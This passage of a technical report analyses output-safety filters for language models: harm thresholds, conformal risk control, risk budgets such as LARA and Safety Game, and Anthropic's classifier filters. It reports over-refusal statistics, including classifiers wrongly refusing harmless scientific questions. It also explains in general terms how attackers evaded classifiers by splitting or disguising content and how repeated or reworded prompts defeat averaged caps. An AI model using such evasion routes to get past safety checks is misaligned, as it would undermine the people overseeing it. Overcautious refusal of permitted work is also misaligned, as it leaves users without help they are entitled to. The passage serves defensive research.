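The test on longer conversations also raises doubt about whether the filter worked as described. In that test, Hossain and colleagues counted how many turns each version of the system could continue without exceeding δ. The version built on MD-Judge, one of their four fine-tuned guard models, lasted about nine turns, but its replies had an average PII risk of 0.57. Nine replies at 0.4 or below, followed by one at 1, would average at most 0.46. Either the filter used a different score from the one in the results, or some replies got past it.

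### Deriving a threshold from costs

A better way to set the threshold is to start from the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that sending a harmful reply costs $C$ times as much as blocking a harmless one, and that a draft has probability $p$ of being harmful. Sending it has an expected cost of $pC$. Blocking it has an expected cost of $1-p$, since the block is a mistake only if the draft was harmless. Blocking is cheaper when

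$$pC > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+C}$$

If sending a harmful reply is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block a reply when its probability of harm exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%.

| Cost of a harmful reply, relative to a wrong block | Block above |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 200 | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.05% |

As the first row shows, if H were a probability, δ = 0.4 would imply that sending a harmful reply is only one and a half times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Hardly anyone would accept that ratio if the harmful reply leaked their bank details and the wrong block only led to a dull message. In practice H is mostly a severity score, so this reading may be unfair, but then we can't infer from 0.4 how much worse one error is than the other.

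The damage from a wrong block depends on what the system sends instead. If another lively draft passes the filter, losing one does almost no damage. If the only alternative is a stalling line, the scammer may lose some interest. A good fallback therefore justifies a stricter filter. If it cuts the damage from a wrong block to a tenth, the ratio rises from 20 to 200 and the threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. A wrong block usually does more damage in an assistant, which is a reason for a higher threshold there.

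Different harms also need different thresholds. A rude remark to a scammer might have a ratio of 2, and a leaked account number a ratio of 2,000, which gives a threshold of 0.05%. No guard model is likely to be accurate at that threshold, so for the worst leaks it is better to use a fixed rule, such as blocking every account number that doesn't belong to the fictional victim.

These thresholds assume calibrated scores. Suppose a guard gives a draft a 2% chance of harm, but 8% of drafts with that score are harmful. At a cost ratio of 20, the system would send the draft even though sending it has an expected cost of 1.6 and blocking it has an expected cost of 0.92. Correcting the scores can reverse many such decisions. For example, temperature scaling with $T = 2$ raises a harm probability of 1.8% to 11.9%, which moves the draft from well below the threshold to well above it.

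Low thresholds are also hard to check. Among 200 drafts that a calibrated guard scores near 5%, about 10 should be harmful, give or take 3, so even careful labelling leaves much uncertainty. A low calibration error over the whole range doesn't help much if the errors are concentrated near the threshold.

If the scores rank drafts sensibly but aren't probabilities, the designer can choose δ by counting both kinds of mistake on labelled drafts. The table uses invented results for 1,000 drafts, 50 of them harmful, with a cost ratio of 20. The last column recalculates the cost for a sample with the same error rates but only 10 harmful drafts.

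| Threshold | Harmful drafts passed | Safe drafts blocked | Total cost | Total cost with 10 harmful drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 95 | 135 | 107 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 30 | 150 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 10 | 310 | 70 |

With the same guard and the same penalties for errors, the limit with the lowest total penalty is 0.2 when 5% of drafts are harmful and 0.4 when 1% are. A limit fitted to scam dialogues can therefore be much too strict for ordinary conversation, where harmful drafts are rare.

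### Most blocked replies may be harmless

Rare harms also make a filter look worse than its error rates suggest. Suppose that 1% of replies are harmful and that the filter catches 95% of them while blocking 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 95. It also blocks 495 of the 9,900 safe replies. The share of blocked replies that are harmful is then

$$\frac{95}{95+495} \approx 16\%$$

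About five out of six blocks are mistakes, although the filter is right 95% of the time on both harmful and safe replies.

The filter is still useful. At a cost ratio of 20, sending every reply would cost 2,000. With the filter, the five harmful replies it misses cost 100 and its wrong blocks cost 495, for a total of 595. The filter is worth having as long as more than 1 in 21 (about 5%) of the replies it blocks are harmful, and here 16% are.

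If harm is rarer, at one draft reply in 10,000, only 0.19% of the drafts the same filter blocks are harmful. The filter then does more harm than good unless sending a harmful reply is over 500 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Harmful drafts could be much more common in a scam conversation, because the user's details are already in the chat and the scammer keeps asking for them. If 20% of drafts are harmful, about 83% of blocks are correct.

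The share of blocks that are mistakes is a poor guide to whether to loosen the threshold, because it depends heavily on how common harm is. The replies just above the threshold are a better guide. If letting a harmful reply through is treated as 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter is too strict when fewer than 1 in 21 of those replies are harmful, whatever the overall share of mistakes.

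### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold may do well on 1,000 examples by chance. Conformal risk control, a statistical method from 2022, corrects for this and gives a guarantee about the next case without assuming anything about how the guard model works.

For the scam-baiter, the designer would take one turn from each of $n$ conversations, have the system write its drafts, and have people label the harmful ones. Let $k(\delta)$ be the number of turns in which at least one harmful draft passes at threshold δ. The designer picks the largest δ for which

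$$\frac{k(\delta)+1}{n+1} \le \beta$$

where β is the acceptable failure rate. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen turn as if it were a failure. If that turn comes from the same source as the others, the chance that a harmful draft passes is at most β, averaged over the possible samples.

With 1,000 turns, the designer can allow up to nine failures if the limit is 1%, but none if it is 0.1%. The designer can't guarantee a failure rate below 1/1,001 with 1,000 turns, even if the filter never fails on them, so guarantees about rare harms require a lot of labelling.

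The method requires that failures never increase as the filter gets stricter. This holds when failures are counted over all the drafts that pass, but it may not hold when only the reply sent is counted. Suppose the top-ranked draft is safe but has a harm score of 0.35, and the runner-up contains a leak that the guard missed and scores only 0.25. Lowering δ from 0.4 to 0.3 removes the safe draft, so the system sends the runner-up instead. Counting a turn as a failure whenever any harmful draft passes avoids this problem. It also covers the reply sent, since a harmful reply must pass the filter to be sent.

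The filter's guarantee holds only if new messages resemble the sample, and a hostile counterpart has no reason to keep them similar. Suppose one unusual style of message always gets a harmful draft past the filter, and that style makes up 0.5% of the sample. The system can still meet its 1% limit. But a scammer who discovers the style can use it in every message, and the filter will then fail every time.

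The system can also break the assumption, because the scam-baiter's models keep learning through federated updates and the same model may write the drafts and score them. After each update, a harm score of 0.4 may mean something slightly different, so the designer would have to repeat the calibration.

Guarantees about how often the filter wrongly blocks honest users are more trustworthy than guarantees about how often it misses attacks. Honest users don't change their questions to get blocked, so their past conversations are a fair guide to future ones. A designer can therefore set the threshold to keep wrong blocks below a chosen rate, then have people attack the system to find out what still gets through. Developers of deployed assistants use much the same approach, but without the formal guarantee.

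### When no draft passes

The scam-baiting paper is inconsistent about what should happen when a draft exceeds δ. Hossain and colleagues define the utility function so that the system discards that draft and considers the others, but in their threat model, δ halts the engagement if replies risk revealing PII or exceed the harm limit. Halting makes sense when all five drafts fail, but not when only one does, which is probably routine.

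When every draft fails the filter, the easiest response is to draft again. New samples from the same prompt may well repeat the fault, so the system should tell the model what was wrong, for instance that every draft mentioned an account. It also needs a limit on the number of attempts, because with endless redrafting a harmful draft would eventually pass the filter. If the filter misses 5% of harmful drafts and every draft is harmful, the chance that at least one gets through is 23% with five drafts and 54% with fifteen, assuming independent errors.

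Redaction works when the harm lies in one detail, because the system can replace that detail with an equivalent one for the fictional victim and score the draft again. The replacement has to read naturally, since a visible mask would look out of place in a message from a confused pensioner. Redaction can't fix the leaking draft in the running example because that draft has no single detail to replace.

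A stalling line is the natural fallback for a scam-baiter. One example from Hossain and colleagues would work well, in which the victim complains that the internet is slow today. A person can check such lines in advance, so they don't need to pass a guard that has just rejected every candidate reply because the scammer's message was alarming. Each line still has to be safe after any message. "OK, one moment" is a bad answer to "Shall I go ahead with the transfer?" because the "OK" could be taken as consent. The system also needs several lines, since a scammer who gets the same one three times may guess that a machine is writing.

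An outright refusal suits an assistant better than a scam-baiting system, because it tends to end the conversation with the scammer. In Bajaj and Edwards's study, scammers often left when ChatGPT broke character.

Handing over to a human gives the decision to someone who knows which details are real. In the scam-baiter's case, this person is the user, who may be the kind of person the scammer was hoping to reach. It would be safer to ask the user whether to end or report the conversation than to ask them to write the next message. Hossain and colleagues include a similar prompt, with options to terminate, continue or report, which appears when the scam score drops below one detector threshold or rises above the other. But they set both thresholds to 0.7, so taken literally the prompt would appear after every turn unless the score was exactly 0.7, and most people would soon switch it off.

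The system can always end the conversation or not answer, and neither leaks anything new. Not answering does little harm by email, where long silences are normal. A sensible order for the scam-baiter is to redraft once with an explanation, then redact, then send a stalling line, and to stop after two or three stalling lines in a row. If several turns pass with no acceptable draft, the scammer is probably asking for something the system shouldn't discuss.

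### A threshold that loosens on demand

Hossain and colleagues mention another solution, "adaptive harm thresholding", which they say prevents stalled conversations by ensuring at least one safe, high-utility reply. They don't specify how the threshold adapts, but presumably δ rises until a reply passes.

In that case, the filter is no longer a hard constraint. With a fixed threshold, every reply sent has a harm score of at most δ. With a threshold that rises as far as necessary, the limit becomes

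$$\max\big(\delta,\ \min_i H(g_i)\big)$$

where the minimum is over the drafts for that turn. If the five drafts have harm scores from 0.5 to 0.9, the system sends the one at 0.5. If they range from 0.8 to 0.9, it sends the one at 0.8, which is the score of the sample reply that gives away a full social security number. Calling that reply safe because it was the best of five would be a stretch.

The threshold would also loosen as a scammer presses harder for details, which is the worst time for it to do so. A narrow question to which every natural answer reveals something raises the scores of all five drafts, so the filter would allow more revealing replies. Scammers would benefit even without knowing that the filter exists, because they press for details anyway.

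With the kind of guard that Lek and colleagues found to be swayed by the prompt, a hostile message can inflate all five scores, and a fixed threshold may then block harmless drafts. This is a reasonable case for adapting the threshold somewhat, but the system can't tell from the scores alone whether they are inflated or the drafts are harmful. The better remedy is a guard that judges the reply separately from the message before it.

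The designer could also cap the threshold. If δ is normally 0.3 and can rise to at most 0.4, the system has a hard constraint at 0.4 and a preference for staying below 0.3. A threshold that only gets stricter, for example after the scammer has obtained some details, also preserves the original guarantee.

If the candidates on every turn include a stalling line already checked against the filter, at least one reply will always pass. The stalling line scores lower than any lively draft that also passes. Including it keeps the conversation going without changing the threshold.

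### Filters in deployed assistants

Assistants face the same choices on a much larger scale. The most detailed public account of a deployed filter comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that guards against jailbreaks, particularly universal ones, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. One classifier screened the user's prompt, and another screened the reply as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a written list of rules, or "constitution".

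The original system refused about 19 more conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both figures were the lowest among the alternatives tested, but 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations is still a lot when nearly all users are honest.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe that system's successor, which screens for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers had got past the earlier system by splitting up harmful content or disguising it, so that the prompt or the reply looked harmless on its own. The new classifiers therefore judge each part of the reply together with the conversation that led to it. An alarming prompt may lead them to flag a safe answer, but in Anthropic's tests the extra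 context seems to have been worth that risk.

Judging whole exchanges with a larger classifier took 50% more computation than the earlier system. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues screen in two stages. A classifier that needs little computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Since a flag at the first stage only leads to another check, the first stage can have a very low threshold for flagging. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model has already calculated while writing. The probe gives the probability of harm as $\sigma(W^\top\psi + b)$, where $\psi$ stands for those numbers and training sets $W$ and $b$. This adds almost no computation.

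When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines it. The final score combines the two:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe's raw score is 1 (a 73% chance of harm) and the classifier's is −3 (about 5%), the combined score is −0.8, or 31%. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

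A scam-baiter can score a complete draft before sending it, but an assistant's answer appears to the user word by word, so the filter has to score it before it is finished. One flag stops the rest of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's score over several tokens, so that a single odd word can't end a harmless answer. In training, they also give the most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest. Otherwise the probe would learn to flag the harmless opening of an answer that becomes dangerous only later.

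They set the main thresholds on honest traffic, in line with the argument about guarantees. For their comparisons, they calibrated classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then paid people to attack them. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

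| System | Compute, relative to earlier system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier system's cost, and the share of the model's own running cost must be much smaller. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic during a month-long shadow deployment on real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the system normally records its decisions without acting on them.

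Comparing the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, as Cunningham and colleagues do, overstates the gain from the new design. Their own version of the earlier system refused only 0.073% of production queries, and both intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one. The 2025 figure also came from whole conversations, in which a filter has several chances to refuse.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, and 13 in the earlier system in 695,000. Because the final system's rate rests on a single discovery, its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the earlier system's rate. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the paid programme found universal attacks on the two-stage system without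 a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. A threshold calibrated on past traffic offers no guarantee against such attacks.

A refusal rate of 0.05% presumably includes some correct refusals, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Given base rates, though, few of the refusals are likely to be correct. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get weapons information and the filter caught them all, 10 of the 500 refusals per million queries would be correct and 490 would be mistakes. Those mistakes may still be well worth accepting when the weapons could kill thousands of people. They won't be spread evenly across users, however. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did, so the filter may refuse a biologist's questions far more often than 0.05% of the time.

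OpenAI's biology safeguards also screen in two stages, but the first stage sorts by topic. As Cunningham and colleagues describe them, a fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology, and a more computationally intensive one examines any that does. Every legitimate biology question therefore gets the second check, which adds computation but needn't stop the user from getting an answer.

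### Answering safely instead of refusing

These filters leave an assistant to either answer or refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that this works poorly for dual-use questions, where the same information serves honest and dangerous purposes, because training a model to refuse makes it guess the user's intention from the prompt. Safe-completion training instead scores the output, penalising unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewarding helpfulness, including indirect help such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

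A model trained this way might explain the principle behind a hazardous process but leave out the steps needed to carry it out. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with this method, was safer on dual-use prompts than the earlier o3 and substantially more helpful, and that its remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI made these comparisons itself, and GPT-5 differed from o3 in other ways, although the paper also reports controlled experiments.

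Where the scam-baiter uses a threshold, safe completion uses a graded penalty, applied during training before any draft exists. It doesn't put a hard limit on harm, so it can't replace a filter for the most dangerous subjects. The two work well together, because a model that has learned to write safe partial answers will trigger the filter less often, and fewer honest users will reach the fallback.

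*ALTSTEER* (2026) falls between refusal and safe completion. The model still refuses the same requests, but it explains why and offers a constructive alternative. This suits requests where even a partial answer is risky because an attacker can build on it in the next message. An honest user may only need to know why the assistant declined and where else to look.

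## Working to a risk budget

The weights in the scam-baiter's formula have no units, so nobody can tell from them whether the system will leak something once in ten conversations or once in ten thousand. With a risk budget, the designer first states how much expected harm is acceptable, then calculates the weight that keeps the system within that limit.

Expected harm is an average, either over many prompts or over a random choice among replies to one prompt. Under both kinds of budget, a single reply can exceed the cap as long as others fall below it, whereas no reply can exceed the threshold δ.

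### From every reply to the average

*Safe RLHF* began in 2023 with a limit on every reply. Its first statement of the goal was to maximise expected reward subject to

$$c(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every reply } y$$

where a cost of zero separates safe replies from unsafe ones. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, because a model can write far more replies than anyone can sample in training. *Safe RLHF* therefore replaced the limit on every reply with a limit on the average.

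The training procedure then adjusts λ, the weight on cost, to keep the average within that limit.

The researchers applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small model of that period, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the model themselves and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Human raters found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original, and the method balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting did. But training fixes that balance in the model's parameters, so a designer who wants a stricter limit has to retrain the model.

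### Deriving the weight without retraining

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method, LARA, that applies the same calculation when the system chooses a reply. LARA leaves the language model unchanged, and the designer calculates λ once from sample prompts.

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model writes reply $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the system sends it. LARA looks for the $\pi$ that solves

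$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c] \le \tau$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ the cost and τ the cap. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the replies sent. It is zero if the system sends whatever the model writes, and it grows as the system favours replies that the model rarely writes. The constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the system would pick the replies with the highest reward scores even where the reward model is probably wrong.

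The next step moves the cap into the objective, with a price λ on each unit of cost above it:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \lambda c] - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \lambda\tau$$

For a given λ, setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives the best choice:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda c(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The score $r - \lambda c$ is the linear penalty from the start of the report, but now the cap determines λ. Putting $\pi_\lambda$ back into the objective leaves a function of λ alone:

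$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\exp\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda\tau$$

The right λ minimises $g$. The slope of $g$ is $\tau - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$, so when λ is positive at the minimum, expected cost equals the cap $\tau$. If expected cost is within the cap without any penalty, λ is zero.

The second derivative of $g$ is the variance of the cost divided by β, which is never negative. A higher λ therefore never increases expected cost, so the designer can find λ by binary search. The designer tries the middle of a range, moves to the upper half if expected cost is over the cap or the lower half if it is under, and repeats. This works only if some way of choosing replies keeps expected cost below the cap, and none does when the model writes only harmful drafts.

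### A case with three replies

Suppose β is 1, the cap is 0, and the model is equally likely to write each of three replies, whose (reward, cost) pairs are (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, −1). The table shows how often the system sends each reply.

| λ | Sends (2, 1) | Sends (1, 0) | Sends (0, −1) | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
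| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | −0.58 | 0.42 |

A binary search between 0 and 3 starts at λ = 1.5, where the expected cost is −0.32, so the search tries a lower λ. At λ = 0.75 the expected cost is 0.16, which is too high. At λ = 1.125 it is −0.08, and further steps approach λ = 1.

At λ = 1, all three replies have a score of 1, because each extra unit of reward comes with one extra unit of cost. The system sends each reply a third of the time, as often as the model would have written it, and meets the cap exactly.

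But it still sends the high-cost reply a third of the time, and those messages are unsafe if zero separates safe from unsafe. The very safe reply, with a cost of −1, offsets them in the budget, but a person who receives the harmful reply doesn't benefit from the extra safety of someone else's.

A limit of zero on every reply would remove the first reply and leave the other two. With the same β and no further penalty, the system would send them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. Expected reward would drop from 1 to 0.73, and no unsafe reply would go out. That loss of reward may not be justified if the unsafe reply is only slightly rude, but it surely is if the reply leaks an account number.

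Negative costs make the averaging worse because they cancel out some of the cost of harmful replies. If cost were the probability of a defined harm, it couldn't fall below zero. A cap of 0.01 would then mean at most one harmful reply in a hundred on average, a limit that a user could at least understand and reject.

### From probabilities to a handful of drafts

Because a real system doesn't know the probability of every possible reply, it draws a few drafts and sends the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. This method is called best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues say that, for methods of this kind, their calibrated λ corresponds to the solution under the expected-cost cap.

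This is an approximation, and in the three-reply case it fails badly. At λ = 0.99, the costly reply scores 1.01, slightly above the others. It is almost certain to be among 20 drafts, so the system sends it nearly every time and expected cost is close to 1. At λ = 1.01, the system nearly always sends the safest reply, and expected cost is close to −1. The approximation fails because best-of-N takes the top-scoring reply, whereas $\pi_\lambda$ spreads probability over replies with similar scores.

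With thousands of varied prompts, these jumps happen at different values of λ and mostly average out. The designer can also avoid the problem by calibrating the rule that the system will really use. For a sample of turns, the designer generates the drafts, selects the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$ in each turn, and calculates the average cost of the selected drafts. Binary search still works, because raising λ can never make this rule switch to a costlier draft from the same set. If $y$ wins at λ₁ and $y'$ wins at a higher λ₂, the two comparisons together give

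$$(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\,\big(c(y)-c(y')\big) \ge 0$$

so the new winner's cost is no higher. The smallest λ that keeps the sample's average under the cap is the one to use, and β disappears from the calculation.

Chittepu and colleagues warn that a system should draw at least as many candidates per prompt in use as it did during calibration. A scam-baiter that writes five candidates per prompt therefore can't simply reuse a λ calibrated with 20.

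They also prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and replies increase. The proof isn't a useful guide to how many are enough, because its error bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the range of the scores. For the three-reply case, with λ between 0 and 3, the theorem's conditions would require more than $10^{18}$ replies per prompt. That is a worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer.

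### LARA's tests

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labeled separately for helpfulness and harm. To find λ, they used 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which took about two minutes, and kept a value near the top of the resulting range as a precaution.

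The next table shows what happened as they tightened the cap for Llama. The system chose among 20 drafts each time.

| Cap on expected cost | λ | Measured expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | – |

The measured risk stayed close to the cap and never exceeded it, so the calibration worked despite the approximation. Tightening the cap from −4 to −4.25 nearly triples the penalty weight λ, and the next step multiplies it by ten, because there are almost no safer drafts left to choose from. At that point, prompting the model to write better drafts would probably help more than increasing the penalty.

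For their main comparison, Chittepu and colleagues used a cap of −4 and a λ of about 0.6, and scored the replies to 1,024 BeaverTails prompts with separate, larger reward and cost models. Best-of-N with this λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the language model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which retrains the model, and about as harmless. Setting λ to 0 made its replies highly harmful, while raising λ from about 0.6 to 2 made them less helpful and only slightly safer. *Safe RLHF* still had the best balance overall, which is a fair argument for retraining if a team has the resources.

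The alternatives that adjust each word as the model writes did worse, and their answers were less helpful than the starting model's. LARA's λ is only a heuristic for these methods because its derivation concerns complete replies.

Qwen's λ was 2.0, and its comparison covered only 256 prompts. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama's replies instead, the ratings hardly changed with λ, possibly because they combined helpfulness and harmlessness into a single measure of quality.

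The choice of caps is less convincing. Chittepu and colleagues set −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because Llama's replies started with a lower cost. These caps reflect what each model could achieve rather than a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. A cap set this way lacks a clear meaning, as does the number it replaces.

Zero may not be a safety boundary here either. Chittepu and colleagues describe training the cost model on comparisons between replies, but don't mention the safe-or-unsafe labels that fix the boundary at zero in *Safe RLHF*. In the table, average cost without any penalty (λ = 0) was already −3.5, so a cap of zero would have changed nothing, yet the separate cost model scored those replies as highly harmful.

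The prompts used for calibration matter as much as the cap, because a hostile user can keep sending the rare kind of prompt that gets harmful answers. Resampling the prompts shows how much λ varies from sample to sample, but it can't add an attack that the original sample doesn't contain.

### A budget for each prompt

One remedy is to apply the cap to each prompt separately, so that low risk in harmless conversations can't offset high risk in hostile ones. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) does this by solving a small optimisation problem before every reply. The method needs only a set of candidate replies, their scores and a safe fallback, so a company can add it to a model it accesses through a paid API.

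They measure each candidate against the fallback. If $M_i$ is the extra helpfulness of candidate $i$, $\Delta_i$ its extra risk and $p_i$ the probability of sending it, the system solves

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_i p_i M_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i \Delta_i \le T$$

where $T$ is the cap on expected extra risk and the probabilities add up to 1. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves almost instantly for a few candidates. The fallback has no extra helpfulness and no extra risk, so it meets any cap of zero or more.

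Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive this from a game in which the assistant must commit to a reply without knowing whether the user is honest. If the user is honest, only helpfulness counts. If the user is hostile, the assistant is penalized for risk above the cap. When the hostile case has enough weight, the best strategy is the solution of the linear program. The user makes no further moves, so the game doesn't cover someone who learns from one answer and asks again.

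For example, suppose the cap is 0.5 and the candidates have (helpfulness, risk) values of (0, 0), (1, 0.2) and (3, 1). The first is the fallback.

| Choice | Expected helpfulness | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle reply | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fallback half the time, riskiest reply half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle reply 62.5%, riskiest reply 37.5% | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Always the riskiest reply | 3 | 1 |

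The third row is the optimum. The middle reply uses 0.2 of the budget, leaving 0.3. Moving all the probability from the middle reply to the riskiest one would add 0.8, so we can move only 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of it.

LARA's risk penalty λ also appears here. At λ = 2.5, the middle and riskiest replies both have a score $M - \lambda\Delta$ of 0.5, and the fallback has a score of 0. The program in effect finds a λ for this one prompt, then divides the probability between the tied replies to use up the risk budget. LARA uses one λ for every prompt, so it can take more risk on prompts where risk brings more reward. Safety Game gives up that advantage to limit the risk on each prompt.

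The limit is still an average, now over the random choice. If an attacker can ask again and the system chooses afresh each time, the riskiest reply appears at least once in five attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.625^5 \approx 0.90$$

A tighter cap only delays the riskiest reply. With a cap of 0.21, that reply has a probability of 0.0125 per attempt, but a program that makes 100 attempts has a 0.72 probability of getting it at least once. A filter that rejected any reply with risk above 0.5 would never send it.

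Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest two ways to make the choice repeatable. The first is to fix the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. If the seed depends on the prompt, an attacker who repeats the same question gets the same answer, though rewording the question may bring a new draw. The second is to always send the reply with the highest probability, but this can push the risk above the cap. If the cap in the example were 0.9, the riskiest reply would have a probability of 0.875, so the system would always send it, at a risk of 1.

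### Allowing for errors in the scores

The program knows only estimated risks, so Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove how much stricter the cap must be to allow for errors. If no risk score is wrong by more than ε, the system should use a cap of

$$T' = T - 2\varepsilon$$

and expected extra risk will then stay within $T$. The factor of 2 arises because $\Delta_i$ is the difference between two scores, the candidate's and the fallback's, and both may be wrong.

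In the example, if the scores are accurate only to within 0.1, the cap drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The riskiest reply's probability then falls from 0.375 to 0.125, and expected helpfulness falls from 1.75 to 1.25. If the scores are accurate only to within 0.25, the cap is zero and only the fallback is left.

The guarantee therefore depends on the largest error, however rare. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh propose estimating ε from repeated scoring, paraphrases or human labels, and choosing a cautiously high value. That works for ordinary mistakes, but a hostile counterpart looks for the wording that produces the largest error, and a sample of ordinary wordings is unlikely to include it.

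They also tested adding random noise to the scores. Moderate noise barely changed the rate of harmful replies, but heavy noise raised it from 0.155 to 0.233. This is reassuring about a noisy scorer but is little evidence about a manipulated one, because random errors fall in both directions, while manipulation could push scores in one.

A more basic difficulty is that the program's risk scores are logarithms of the probability that a reply is unsafe, and the average of these logarithms can be low even when the average probability is high. Suppose the fallback has a 3% chance of being unsafe, and two candidates have chances of 90% and 0.1%. The first is 30 times as risky as the fallback and the second a thirtieth as risky, so their extra risks on the log scale are 3.4 and −3.4. Sending each half the time gives an average extra risk of zero, which satisfies a cap of zero even though the chance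 of an unsafe reply is 45%.

Replacing the logarithms with probabilities would fix this, and the linear program and the proof would still work. The cap would then limit the expected probability of harm, which is presumably what a designer thinks it limits.

### Does the program beat a threshold?

A linear program is more complicated than a filter, so it should make better choices from the same scores. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested this on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. Each has 16 replies from various language models, and people have labelled which ones comply. Llama Guard 3 supplied the risk scores for every rule, so only the rules differed.

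The threshold rule drops every reply whose probability of being unsafe is above the threshold and picks the most helpful of the rest. Another rule picks the reply that Llama Guard rates safest. In the table, harm rate is the expected rate of complying with the unsafe request. Refusal quality is another language model's rating, from 1 to 3, of how informative the safe replies were.

| Rule | Harm rate | Safe choices out of 440 | Refusal quality |
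|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.1 | 0.109 | 392 | – |
| Threshold 0.3 | 0.152 | 292 | – |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.180 | 284 | 2.02 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 0.220 | 226 | – |
| Safest reply | 0.157 | 436 | 1.99 |
| Linear program, cap −5 | 0.011 | 436 | 2.01 |
| Linear program, cap −2 | 0.155 | 419 | 2.11 |
| Linear program, cap 0 | 0.397 | 262 | 1.95 |

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's main claim is that the program, with a cap of −2, makes 81 more safe choices than any threshold. They get 81 by subtracting 338, the figure in their text for the strictest threshold, from 419, but their table lists 392 for that threshold. The harm rate supports the table, since 392 safe choices leave 48 unsafe ones out of 440, or 0.109. The program then makes only 27 more safe choices than the threshold, and the threshold has the lower harm rate.

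Nguyen and Tran-Thanh first released *Safety Game* in October 2025, and the version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, still contains both figures. The lay summary on the conference page repeats the general claim that the method keeps safe, useful answers that a pass/fail filter would reject, and doesn't mention a correction.

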